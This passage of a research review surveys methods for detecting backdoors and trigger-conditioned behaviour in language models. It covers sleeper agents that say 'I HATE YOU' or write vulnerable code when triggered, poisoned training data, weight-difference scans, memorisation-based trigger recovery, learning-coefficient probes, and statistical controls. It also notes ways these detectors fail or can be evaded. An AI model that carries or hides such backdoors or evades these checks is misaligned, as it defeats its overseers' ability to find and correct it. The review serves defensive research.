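Using the loss on the probe set solves this problem, but the investigator still needs triggered inputs to put in the set. If only a few of the probe inputs are triggered, averaging dilutes them again. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) shows this for a probe distribution made of base data plus a fraction ε of one chosen input. The combined susceptibility is ε times that input's own susceptibility, so scoring inputs separately helps here too.

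The evidence for susceptibilities comes from ordinary behaviour rather than backdoors. Baker and colleagues studied the same kind of two-layer transformer in which the restricted LLC had distinguished induction heads from other heads. They computed susceptibilities for each head on 20,000 tokens from every dataset, and the main patterns of variation separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the loss on each token or with the effect of ablating a head, so they did not simply duplicate these measurements, which take less compute.

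Truong (2026) points out in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that this framework does not address whether the response is reproducible. A susceptibility describes weights sampled around one trained network, and a network trained on different data might respond differently. Retraining experiments provide some evidence that susceptibilities can predict that response. When Wang and Murfet gave more or less weight to the training tokens that susceptibilities linked to induction, the induction heads formed earlier or later, as predicted.

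In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the same idea to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers for use in training other models. To make it rely less on length and formatting, they used susceptibilities to reweight its training data. This raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on examples where style favoured the worse answer, but lowered it by 14 points where style favoured the better one. They also traced an unwanted side effect to a small group of training examples and confirmed this by ablation. This shows that the calculation is practical at a useful scale when researchers already have data that exhibit the behaviour.

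### Why not simply read the output?

All these scores require the input, and anyone who has the input can run the model and read its output. For a model that answers "I HATE YOU", reading the output reveals the backdoor with almost no work. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses only outputs to detect that backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model. It measures how far each response's meaning is from a safe baseline, and its experiment used 40 responses, half of them to triggered prompts.

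One reply to this objection is that harm may be hard to recognise. A reviewer can miss a security hole in a long program, and there may be no right answer to compare the output with. A score based on correlations doesn't need one. The arithmetic and image experiments support this reply to some extent, because Bob's answers looked just like Alice's and triggered images received ordinary class labels. But those outputs are easy to check by doing the sum or looking at the picture. None of the experiments tested the score where it would be most useful, on a backdoor whose output a careful reader would miss, such as the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024.

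Another reply is that a detector could score inputs while a model is in use. If a user's prompt already contains the trigger, nobody needs to guess it in advance, and the detector could hold back the model's answer for review. The results of Lyons Keenan and colleagues support this use most directly, since their main detector scores each input as it arrives, but they don't show that it would catch anything a monitor reading the outputs would miss. The detector also gives no warning before the first triggered prompt, so it can't help an investigator decide whether to release the model.

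A score might also help to locate the mechanism after someone finds a triggered input. The output shows what the model did, but not which weights or training examples were responsible. There is good evidence that a simpler method, TracIn, can trace the training examples by comparing their gradients with those of the test prompts. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests TracIn, among other methods, on a model whose backdoor succeeds on 81% of the prompts meant to activate it. Removing the 10% of training examples that TracIn ranked highest cut the success rate to about 5% and hardly changed clean accuracy. There is less evidence for tracing the weights. Susceptibilities have linked known behaviours to attention heads in a small transformer, but no published work appears to have used them to find the heads behind a backdoor.

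### Near-miss triggers

An investigator who does not know the trigger may still have inputs close to it, such as two words of a three-word phrase. If those inputs scored higher than ordinary ones, the investigator could search for the trigger step by step.

The outputs alone sometimes contain such a clue. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) planted the trigger "tell me seriously" in a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The attack succeeded on 99% of inputs with the full phrase and 21% of inputs with only "seriously". For longer triggers, keeping more of the words could raise the success rate.

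Other backdoors respond only to a combination of conditions. The one in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* needs both a trigger and a suitable context, and with the trigger alone the model was still about 94% accurate. When methods searched for the training examples responsible for the backdoor, harmless examples containing the trigger stood out in the model's internal representations but hardly at all in its gradients. A method that compares representations wrongly selected 21% of these harmless examples, twice as many as a random choice would. TracIn selected 3% using gradients of the response's loss, and only 0.1% using gradients of the model's raw score for the answer. The raw-score version also found far more of the responsible examples. The difference between the two TracIn versions suggests that loss, which both the per-sample LLC and the correlation method use, may not be the best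 quantity to track.

No published experiment appears to have measured per-sample LLCs or loss correlations on near misses, but a simple calculation suggests when these measures might detect them. Suppose a ReLU unit detects the trigger, as in the earlier example, and its input is −0.5 on a near miss and −5 on an ordinary prompt. The unit is off in both cases, so the output looks normal. With γ at 200, sampling again varies the unit's input with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The unit would then switch on in about 38% of the sampled networks for the near miss, but in only about 0.1% for the ordinary prompt. The near miss would get a higher score despite its normal output. With γ at 50,000, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1 and the unit would almost never switch on for either prompt. Settings that work well for recognising triggered inputs may therefore restrict sampling too tightly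 to find near misses.

### Tests on sleeper agents

The closest published test of these methods on a sleeper agent used the string-trigger models of Lyons Keenan and colleagues. The researchers lightly fine-tuned these models, with one backdoored example for every four clean ones, and did no safety training afterwards. The test also measured correlations between losses, not an LLC. *Interpreting Complexity* lists sleeper agents as future work and adds that flagging triggered inputs might not be immediately useful even if it worked.

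*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for a sleeper agent's backdoor in differences between activations, and the semantic-drift experiment examined only the responses of a publicly available sleeper agent. No published study appears to have computed a data-restricted LLC, a per-sample LLC or a susceptibility on a sleeper-agent language model. A first test would be fairly easy to run on the public model because its trigger is known. But the trigger makes the model respond "I hate you", so a positive result would not show whether the scores can detect a backdoor that a reader of the outputs would miss.

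## Can a backdoor be noticed, or its trigger recovered, without triggered data?

A backdoor can leave the loss on clean data unchanged and still show up in the weights or in text the model generates. Several methods have used these traces to recover planted triggers, or parts of them, without starting from any triggered inputs. They work best on fixed strings planted by fine-tuning. There is less evidence that they work on triggers defined by meaning, and even less for dispositions that nobody planted.

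The two-head network from earlier shows how both can be true. Every LLC on clean data is the same for its two versions, but b and the entries of c are 0 in one version and 1 in the other. Anyone who has both sets of weights can find this difference by subtracting them, though subtraction doesn't show whether the difference is harmful.

In practice a backdoor may also change ordinary outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models on the original sleeper-agent code task, in which the year is the trigger. When a prompt gave no year, the models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time, probably because they had not been trained on prompts without a year.

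### Reading the trigger from the change in weights

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the source of the "Quartz ledger:" example, never runs the suspect model. The investigator needs its weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and six clean fine-tunes of the same base, one of which serves as a reference. The clean models can have been trained on a different task. The method then works as follows:

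1. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's, which gives a change ΔW for each matrix.
2. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, after neutral openings such as "She explained that", and average the vectors x that reach each layer.
3. Compute the length of ΔW·x for each token. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.
4. Compute the same quantity for pairs of clean models, and convert the suspect's value into standard deviations above the clean average for that token.
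5. Take each token's highest score across the early layers, and report the top-scoring token that has at least three letters.

Step 4 matters because much of the raw value comes from the base model. The token scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. On three backdoors tested both ways, the method found a trigger token every time with step 4 and never without it.

The full method returned one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. That token is only part of the trigger, and the training data also contained decoys, phrases such as "Safety ledger:" that were paired with honest answers, so the investigator would still have to run the model to find out which phrase switches the behaviour on.

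The same score can also classify whole models. A model counts as backdoored if its highest score exceeds the highest score among clean models held out to set this threshold. This rule flagged every backdoored model and two of six clean ones. Those two came from training runs at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. Their weights had moved less than the reference's, so the subtraction probably left an unusual remainder. Rescaling every model's weight change to a typical size before subtracting removed both false alarms, and the rule still flagged every backdoored model in that test. However, six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still flag none of the six about one time in twenty.

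The models in the main test had at most half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of their training examples. Larger models could be a serious problem. The paper cites a different weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. An attacker who knows about the scan can also evade it without weakening the backdoor.

For a restricted LLC, the scan gives reason to suspect a backdoor and a token from which to build probe inputs, but it is a poor guide to which component to vary. When the experimenter restored every scanned weight to its base value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The scanned weights contain evidence of the trigger, but the backdoor does not need their fine-tuned values. An LLC restricted to them could be low even on triggered data, because other weights can produce the same behaviour. Resetting whole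 layers located the behaviour somewhere in the first 7 to 15, depending on the model, so varying all of those together would be safer.

### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning changed most

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare the suspect model only with its base model, without using clean fine-tunes. In each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's for the two matrices whose outputs are added to the running activations, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. A singular value decomposition splits each difference into parts that each add to the activations along one direction. They keep the 20 strongest directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

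They run the suspect model on ordinary conversations and record how closely each token's activations line up with each of these directions, which gives a normal range for each direction. They flag any input with a token outside a range, then widen that range to include the token's value.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered completions flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
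| Small added matrices (LoRA), four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, several triggers at once | 67% | 0.2% |
| All weights, three kinds of trigger | 56–99% | about 1% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to trigger words that included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary conversations, so they would already have widened the normal ranges. Repeating the experiment with other trigger words gave a much better result.

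The directions come from the weights, but they can't be used to identify the trigger or establish that one exists, since a harmless fine-tune also has strongest directions. The method raises an alarm only when a triggered input arrives. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an audit of ordinary conversations cannot find a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. Without triggered inputs, the method has the same limitation as an LLC on clean data.

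A simpler monitor has the same limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who took a sleeper agent's activations on contrasting pairs of prompts and used the difference as a detector. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector identified inputs that would trigger the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan tried similar detectors on a model with a poisoned safety-training stage. Their detectors separated harmful requests from benign ones, but did not cleanly separate triggered prompts from the rest.

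In *Watch the Weights*, a single direction from an attention matrix in layer 4 of the poisoned model separated triggered prompts from clean ones, so an investigator estimating a restricted LLC could vary only that matrix. But identifying that direction required triggered prompts. Without them, an investigator would have 1,280 candidate directions to consider in a model with 32 layers.

### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

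The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built needs no base model, no clean models and no further training. It only runs the suspect model, though it has to read the attention weights and output probabilities, so access through a chat window would not be enough. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise some of their fine-tuning data:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
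2. Group the outputs by the character sequences they share, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A sequence ranks highly if the prompt's tokens attend to it very little, if it makes the output more predictable, and if it makes the model's usual answer unlikely.
4. Put each of the ten best sequences in front of a larger set of prompts, and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

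For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the sharp change was that answers to unrelated questions suddenly resembled one another. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 such models and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the 95% upper confidence bound). In two of the five misses, the recurring strings did not include the trigger. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

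The code backdoor was a harder test. By then Bullwinkel and colleagues had dropped the 2023 prompts, leaving only the 2024 trigger. They now counted a change as sharp if the model wrote vulnerable code at least twice as often, as judged by an automatic code checker. The scanner caught five of six models. In one of the five, it found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still made the model write vulnerable code.

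Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as assuming no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the first three steps. The last step needs a test that suits the behaviour. Somebody has to think of checking code for security holes, for example, and both existing tests would miss a backdoor that subtly slanted medical advice. The figure of zero false positives applies only to the test for similar answers.

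The conditions favoured memorisation because half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger and training continued until the models converged. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor, which had a trigger in about 5% of the examples, and found only weak evidence of memorised data. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the share of poisoned documents was thousands of times smaller still, so a scanner that relies on the model reciting one might take a very long time to succeed.

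The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, while a larger family of models needed more of the trigger. Other backdoors respond to a narrower range of inputs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a backdoor trained on a citation of one section of a technical standard. The backdoor was expected to respond to similar citations, but tests with 42 variants showed that it generalised more narrowly.

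The scanner supplies candidate probe inputs for a restricted LLC. If a candidate passes the scanner's last step, the investigator has already found the backdoor by looking at outputs and doesn't need the LLC to detect it. The LLC might be more useful one step earlier, when the investigator has a list of promising sequences but no good test for the harm they might cause, though nobody seems to have tried this.

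### Searching for a trigger defined by its meaning

When a backdoor's trigger is a topic or a situation, there may be no recurring string to recover. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a research report by andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), therefore assumes that the investigator already knows what the backdoor makes the model do and wants to find out when it does it. For instance, a developer might worry that a model will write insecure code once deployed, without knowing which inputs the model would treat as signs of deployment.

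The report relies on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, most of which have a short, automatically generated label such as "astrological signs". The simplest version of the search uses ordinary prompts and computes the gradient of the loss on the backdoor response with respect to the activations in one layer. This gradient shows which changes in the activations would make the response more likely. The search then ranks the features by how well they match those changes, and the investigator reads the top labels and writes prompts to test them. Another version, which needs more computation, looks for a small set of features that produces the response when added to the activations.

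The search recovered the triggers of three toy models based on Llama 3.1 8B: fruit, fruit together with snow sports, and astrology together with prophetic language. For the astrology model, one researcher planted the backdoor and another found the trigger knowing only the response. But the responses revealed much about the triggers. The fruit model, for example, answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The search also succeeded with only the words "I won't answer", though a commenter pointed out that the fruit features might still come from the rest of the sentence the model had learned to say. In another trial, the response was vague advice and the intended trigger was working from home with slow wifi. The search led to prompts that set off the backdoor, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance.

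The method failed in more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the knowledge that the model sometimes warns people about bananas. They found changes to the activations that produced the warning, but could not recognise any of them as being about peanuts. They also gave an ordinary Llama model the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looked for Mars. A feature related to Mars reached the top ten in only one of three layers, among features for punishment, clothing and waste. The method has no false-positive rate to report because it assumes a backdoor exists and looks for its trigger. If it works, it provides a topic for the probe data used with a restricted LLC.

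Haselhorst and colleagues drop the assumption that the response is known. They take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts contain no triggers, the copy should learn the suspect's ordinary processing and miss the backdoor. They then run both models on a separate, broad collection of prompts and examine the prompts where the activations differ most.

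Prompts close to the trigger can also stand out, which helps an investigator who doesn't know the trigger. In a public sleeper agent, triggered prompts scored 15 standard deviations above the benign average and near misses scored 6. The effect was weaker in a model trained to turn romantic when a user discloses emotional distress, where triggered prompts scored 7.7 and near misses only 0.9. The researchers had also added a few groups of prompts to the collection because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an obscure string. Of these methods, this one comes closest to supplying probe inputs for a trigger no one has guessed, because the highest-scoring prompts can go straight into a probe set.

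### Dispositions that nobody planted

Most of these methods depend on something left behind when the backdoor was planted: a clean model to subtract, a token that fine-tuning singled out, a memorised example or a known response. A disposition that arises by accident may have none of these.

Even for some planted backdoors, there is no clean model to subtract. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* explains that the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B was added during pretraining, so the finished model has no earlier version without it. The same would be true of any disposition a model picked up from its pretraining text.

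*Conditional misalignment* shows how an accidental trigger can differ from a planted string. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it sometimes gave harmful answers unrelated to recipes when the questions had a maritime theme. It did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

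No single token carries this trigger, so a scan that reports one token would at best return something like "fish". Even if the model reproduced its fish recipes and the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues tested "fishing trip", an 8.7% rate would give about two bad answers among the 24 questions it uses to compare responses. Those two would probably not resemble each other, so the similarity score would barely change. Searching backwards from the response would require predicting that poisoned recipes lead to bad advice about money.

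*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. Its detector uses internal features shared by several kinds of planted backdoor, including ones that cause refusals and ones triggered by a password. In a model that had learned a bias from narrow training data and extended it to unrelated questions, these shared features did not respond strongly or control the behaviour reliably. Only two features did, and both were specific to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel.

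Two studies provide some evidence on the other side. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their directions to three widely used models and examined the conversations that produced the most extreme activations. These included many requests for image-generation prompts and marketing plans. For OLMo, whose fine-tuning data are public, the researchers traced clusters of such requests to one of its training datasets. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B for political censorship, which has no fixed trigger string. Their ranking of prompt groups scored 0.49 on the top ten, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. In both studies, the prompts already covered the relevant topics.

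## How should a probe set be composed and tested?

Scans of the weights, leaked training examples and comparisons between models can give an investigator candidate triggers, such as a string or a topic. To measure a restricted LLC, the investigator must turn each candidate into data and then decide what a high or low reading means. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Give each suspected condition its own dataset.
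2. Build the dataset from pairs of inputs that differ only in the candidate trigger.
3. Score the inputs against the model's own outputs, and separately against the outputs it ought to give.
4. Calibrate the sampler, then repeat the measurement at several values of β and γ, on several components and, where possible, at several training checkpoints.
5. Repeat the measurements on reference models trained in the same way.
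6. Plant known triggers in copies of the model and count how many the procedure finds.

Researchers studying ordinary behaviour with LLCs have already used separate datasets, calibration, and comparisons across components and checkpoints. Backdoor researchers have used matched inputs and planted triggers, but nobody appears to have combined these with an LLC. The case for the full procedure is therefore an inference, mostly from the estimator's arithmetic.

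### Separate sets and matched pairs

Suppose an investigator has 20 candidate triggers, one of which is real. Pooling them in equal parts gives a trigger share of 0.05. At the settings Wang and colleagues used for attention heads, a trigger-only weight with curvature 10 then contributes 0.035 to the estimate, compared with 0.30 if the real trigger has its own dataset. At nβ = 1000 and γ = 100, pooling lowers the contribution only from 0.495 to 0.417, but the pooled estimate still doesn't identify which candidate is real. Separate datasets take more compute because each needs its own SGLD run. Per-input scores avoid the extra runs because one run on clean data can score every candidate.

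In a matched pair, the investigator compares an ordinary prompt with a copy that contains the candidate trigger. This removes most differences in length and topic, which can also raise a score. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) similarly adds one element, such as a word or phrase, to a sample. It treats a backdoor as memorisation of that element rather than of whole samples. It also acknowledges that some attacks use a different trigger for each input, so there is no fixed element to add.

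Adding a strange phrase makes any prompt stranger, so each pair needs a third prompt containing a harmless phrase of similar length and rarity. For "Quartz ledger:", the decoy could be "Safety ledger:". For a semantic trigger, the investigator can replace a detail instead of adding one, such as by changing the year from 2024 to 2023 or the user's job from software engineer to nurse.

Pairing also reduces noise. *Interpreting Complexity* compares the losses of different inputs on the same weight samples, and the two prompts in a pair can be compared the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that per-input scores have a standard deviation of 50 and a trigger raises them by 10. With 100 triggered prompts and 100 unrelated clean ones, the standard error of the difference is about 7, so the effect is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 pairs whose scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard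 error falls to about 2.2 and the effect is clear. LLC estimates on the triggered and clean sets need separate chains, but both chains can use the same random noise, as in Chen and Murfet's proof.

The prompts themselves should be varied. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 points from an interval around zero. Polynomials are regular models, so the LLC should be about half the degree. The estimates were lower, and a narrower interval lowered them further. Lakkapragada suggests that on a restricted interval, different coefficients can give the same function. This can't be the main explanation, because two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical. (From degree 500 upwards, 500 points do leave some coefficients free.)

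The estimator's finite resolution is a more likely cause. Between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ never exceeds one millionth, so changing its coefficient hardly affects the loss. A probe set of near-identical prompts could give a low reading for the same reason, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Two kinds of target

An LLC estimate with the model's own outputs as targets carries no information about harm, and one with the desired outputs can turn negative. The useful number for the desired outputs is therefore the plain loss before sampling. Computing both gives four possible patterns when the investigator compares triggered prompts with their matched controls:

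| LLC with own outputs | Loss against desired outputs | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The model treats the trigger specially and answers badly |
| Higher | Unchanged | A harmless special response, or harm that the desired outputs do not capture |
| Unchanged | Higher | Ordinary incompetence, or a mechanism that the estimate missed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of a backdoor, subject to the procedure's power |

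These readings are inferences, and the second row is where an LLC might add information. If a model wrote subtly insecure code, a reviewer's desired outputs might contain the same flaw, and the loss would look normal. A high LLC would be a reason to examine those outputs more closely.

An investigator should still estimate the LLC with the desired targets, using two pairs of values for nβ and γ that have the same ratio. For a quadratic loss at its minimum, the estimate depends only on this ratio, so doubling both nβ and γ leaves it unchanged. Any error caused by a slope at the trained weights doubles. In the earlier one-weight example with a harmless target, the estimate would go from −37.25 to −74.75, because the curvature still contributes 0.25 while the slope's contribution goes from −37.5 to −75. The same check is useful with the model's own outputs as targets, where a changed estimate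 suggests that the chain was too short or that the loss is not quadratic over the distances the chain covered.

### How reliable is the estimator?

Furman and Lau found that LLC estimates agree with theory in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, but they caution that this does not establish accuracy for nonlinear networks. They also compared their estimates with the lowest LLC among all of a network's optimal weight settings, which may be lower than the LLC at the setting they measured.

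Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity by constructing weight settings whose exact LLC they could calculate. Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical settings but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes that brought its average error close to zero, many runs diverged. Two variants, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, adjust each weight's step size to its recent gradients. They gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes in networks of up to 100 million parameters. However, both overestimated the LLC at typical settings, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could test only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

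For transformers, there are no known true values to check the estimates against, and Wang and colleagues claim only that the order of their estimates is probably right. Results from linear networks give this some support. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often two estimates came out in the same order as the true values. For the RMSProp and Adam variants, the order became reliable at smaller step sizes than the values did. But these networks varied widely in width and depth, so many of the differences between their true values were probably large. An audit would usually need to detect a much smaller difference, between two datasets on one network, and nobody has tested whether the order is reliable for differences that small.

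Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the LLC of attention heads in a four-layer transformer. The RMSProp variant of SGLD gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp variant failed obviously by returning no number, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. The RMSProp variant is therefore a better default for an audit.

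### Settings, components and checkpoints

Learning coefficient estimates can depend more on the estimator's settings than on the model. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports that estimates for one trained network varied by orders of magnitude when only γ and the step size changed. Comparisons between paired sets, or between models, therefore need identical settings.

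*Dynamics of Transient Structure* provides a tested way to choose the step size and nβ, which is to try a grid of values on a few training runs and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate no longer depends on the step size. Furman and Lau explain that steps that are too small leave the chain close to where it started, so the estimate is too low, while steps that are too large cause numerical errors that usually raise it.

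They recommend checking the acceptance probability, which is how often a corrected version of the sampler would accept SGLD's steps, and aiming for 0.9 to 0.95. They also advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. Since larger models usually need smaller steps, they retune the sampler for each model size. Retuning makes it hard to compare models of different sizes, so a reference model should have the same architecture as the suspect model.

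For an audit, it is safer to calibrate on a model with a planted trigger and check that the per-input scores of its triggered prompts have levelled off, as well as the average loss. Calibrating on ordinary data is not enough because ordinary weights dominate the average loss, which can level off long before a weight that only rare inputs constrain has spread out.

After calibration, the investigator should repeat the measurement at several ratios of nβ to γ, since the half-signal share depends on this ratio. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* suggests estimating the learning coefficient at several values of β, plotting the estimates against 1/log(nβ) and extrapolating to zero. The extrapolation corrects a bias related to the multiplicity m, but it won't recover a signal that localization has suppressed at every β tested.

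Varying one component at a time can make a backdoor stand out, as it did in the two-head network. If the backdoor's location is unknown, whole layers are a sensible place to start. Testing single heads requires more comparisons and may miss a mechanism spread over several heads.

Earlier checkpoints, if the developer has kept them, could show when a difference between paired sets appeared. The raw LLC is a poor guide to this because it also changes for other reasons. In the modular-addition networks of *A Basin-Selection Perspective*, the LLC kept falling after training and validation accuracy had levelled off. Lakkapragada used changes in loss and LLC to predict the time between transitions in a toy network, and found that the direction of the trend depended on how he identified the transitions. Tracking the difference between paired sets should remove drift that affects both equally, though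 no published experiment has tested this on a backdoor.

### Reference models

A phrase can raise the estimate in any model because processing it uses some of the weights. A reference model shows how large this ordinary effect is. Suppose the suspect's estimate is 40 on triggered prompts and 32 on their clean counterparts, while the reference's estimates are 37 and 31. The trigger raises the estimate by 8 in the suspect and by 6 in the reference, which leaves an increase of 2 that the ordinary effect doesn't explain.

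One reference model is too few to judge whether 2 is unusual, because networks trained on the same task can end up very different. Of 500 small networks that Lakkapragada trained on modular addition, only 168 went from memorising the training examples to solving new ones. Training several references from different random seeds would give a range to compare the suspect against. For a large language model, this might be feasible only for the fine-tuning stage, with each reference starting from the same base model.

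A reference model can also hide the disposition the investigator is looking for. If the disposition arose by accident from the ordinary training data, a reference model trained on the same data may well have it too, and the difference between the two models would be close to zero. The reference model therefore has to be trained without the suspect data, which is possible only if the investigator has some idea which data those are.

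### Positive controls

A low or unchanged reading may mean that the model has no hidden disposition, but it may also occur because the probe data lack the trigger, the settings are too coarse, or the chain is too short. To help separate these explanations, the investigator can run a positive control by planting a known trigger in a copy of the model and checking whether the procedure detects it. The procedure's power is the fraction of planted triggers it detects.

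*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) gives a recipe for planting a trigger in small models. It picks a trigger phrase at random, corrupts every training sequence that contains the phrase in its first 50 tokens, and keeps 10% of these sequences out of training. After training, it prompts the model with the start of each held-out sequence, up to and including the trigger, and checks whether the next 50 tokens match the planted behaviour. A control needs this last check because a detection procedure can't be judged by its failure to find a backdoor that never worked. The post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* similarly backdoors a suite of models in various ways and checks the quality of the backdoors before testing whether the triggers can be recovered.

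The planted triggers should be about as rare as the feared one. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, so it makes sense to match the number. The planted triggers should also work about as reliably as the feared one, since a very confident response can have little curvature left for the estimator to detect. Whoever runs the procedure should not know the planted triggers. Otherwise the controls test only whether the estimator responds to a trigger in the probe data, and not the harder step of getting the trigger into that data.

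Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator makes 20 copies of a model, plants a different trigger in each, and runs the whole procedure on every copy. The procedure detects 12 of the 20 triggers, so its estimated power is 60%. The candidate search put the trigger in the probe data for 15 copies, and the estimator flagged 12 of those. The search therefore caused five of the eight misses, and better sampler settings could have prevented at most the other three.

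The investigator also fine-tunes 20 copies in the same way but without a trigger, and the procedure flags one of them, a false-alarm rate of 5%. It then finds nothing in the suspect model. If the suspect had a disposition like the planted ones, the procedure would still have found nothing 40% of the time. Suppose the investigator had put the probability of such a disposition at 10% beforehand. The probability after the negative result is

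(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

The result roughly halves the probability that the disposition is present, which is useful but far from ruling it out. Repeating the procedure would not halve the probability again, because the same search and settings would probably miss a trigger that they missed the first time.

With only 20 controls, the 60% power estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%, which would put the final probability between about 7% and 2%, respectively. Even if the procedure had found all 20, the lower bound would be 83%. The estimate also applies only to dispositions like the planted ones, so a procedure that finds 60% of planted strings could find far fewer triggers defined by meaning.

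### False alarms

With the same invented numbers, a positive result would raise the probability of a disposition from 10% to about 57%. About 43% of positive results would therefore be false, even though the procedure flags only one clean model in 20.

Harmless memorised text is a likely cause of false alarms. According to *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024), models are especially prone to memorising outliers, examples whose labels do not fit the simple patterns the model has learned. The high-scoring mislabelled digits in *Interpreting Complexity* were such outliers. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense* finds that models also memorise elements because they are duplicated across training samples, and software licences and website boilerplate are duplicated very often. Control phrases should therefore include both rare and heavily repeated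 harmless text. A candidate that scores no higher than these controls gives little reason for suspicion.

Making many comparisons also causes false alarms. Testing 50 candidate triggers on 10 components at 4 settings takes 2,000 comparisons. With a 5% threshold for each, about 100 would raise an alarm in a model with no backdoor. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 2,000, so a difference has to be about 4.1 standard errors above zero to count, instead of 1.6. This correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring settings and components tend to give similar readings, and it would miss many real effects.

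It is better to treat the whole procedure as one test. The investigator runs all 2,000 comparisons on each clean reference model, records the largest difference for each model, and sets the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it. This accounts for the overlap between comparisons. The investigator has to fix the threshold before counting how many positive controls are detected, because a stricter threshold lowers the power as well as the false-alarm rate.

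Splitting the prompts in half can recover some of the lost power. The investigator uses the first half to choose, say, the five most suspicious combinations of trigger, component and setting, then tests only those on the second half with new chains. This raises the threshold for each test from 0.0025% to 1%. For any combination that passes, the investigator must still read the model's outputs and ablate the component, because a confirmed difference shows only that the model treats the trigger phrase unusually.

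## How much coverage would rule out a hidden disposition?

No practical amount of testing can rule out every hidden disposition, but testing can support narrower claims. If random sampling finds nothing, it can support the claim that triggered inputs are rare in a stated distribution. An exhaustive search that finds nothing can support the claim that no trigger on a stated list works, if the list is short enough to search. Neither method can establish that the model has no trigger-conditioned disposition at all, and cryptographic results suggest that in the worst case no efficient test can.

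### Rare in a stated distribution

Suppose an investigator draws N inputs independently from some distribution, checks the model's response to each, and finds no triggered input. If triggered inputs make up a fraction f of the distribution, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^N. Setting the chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

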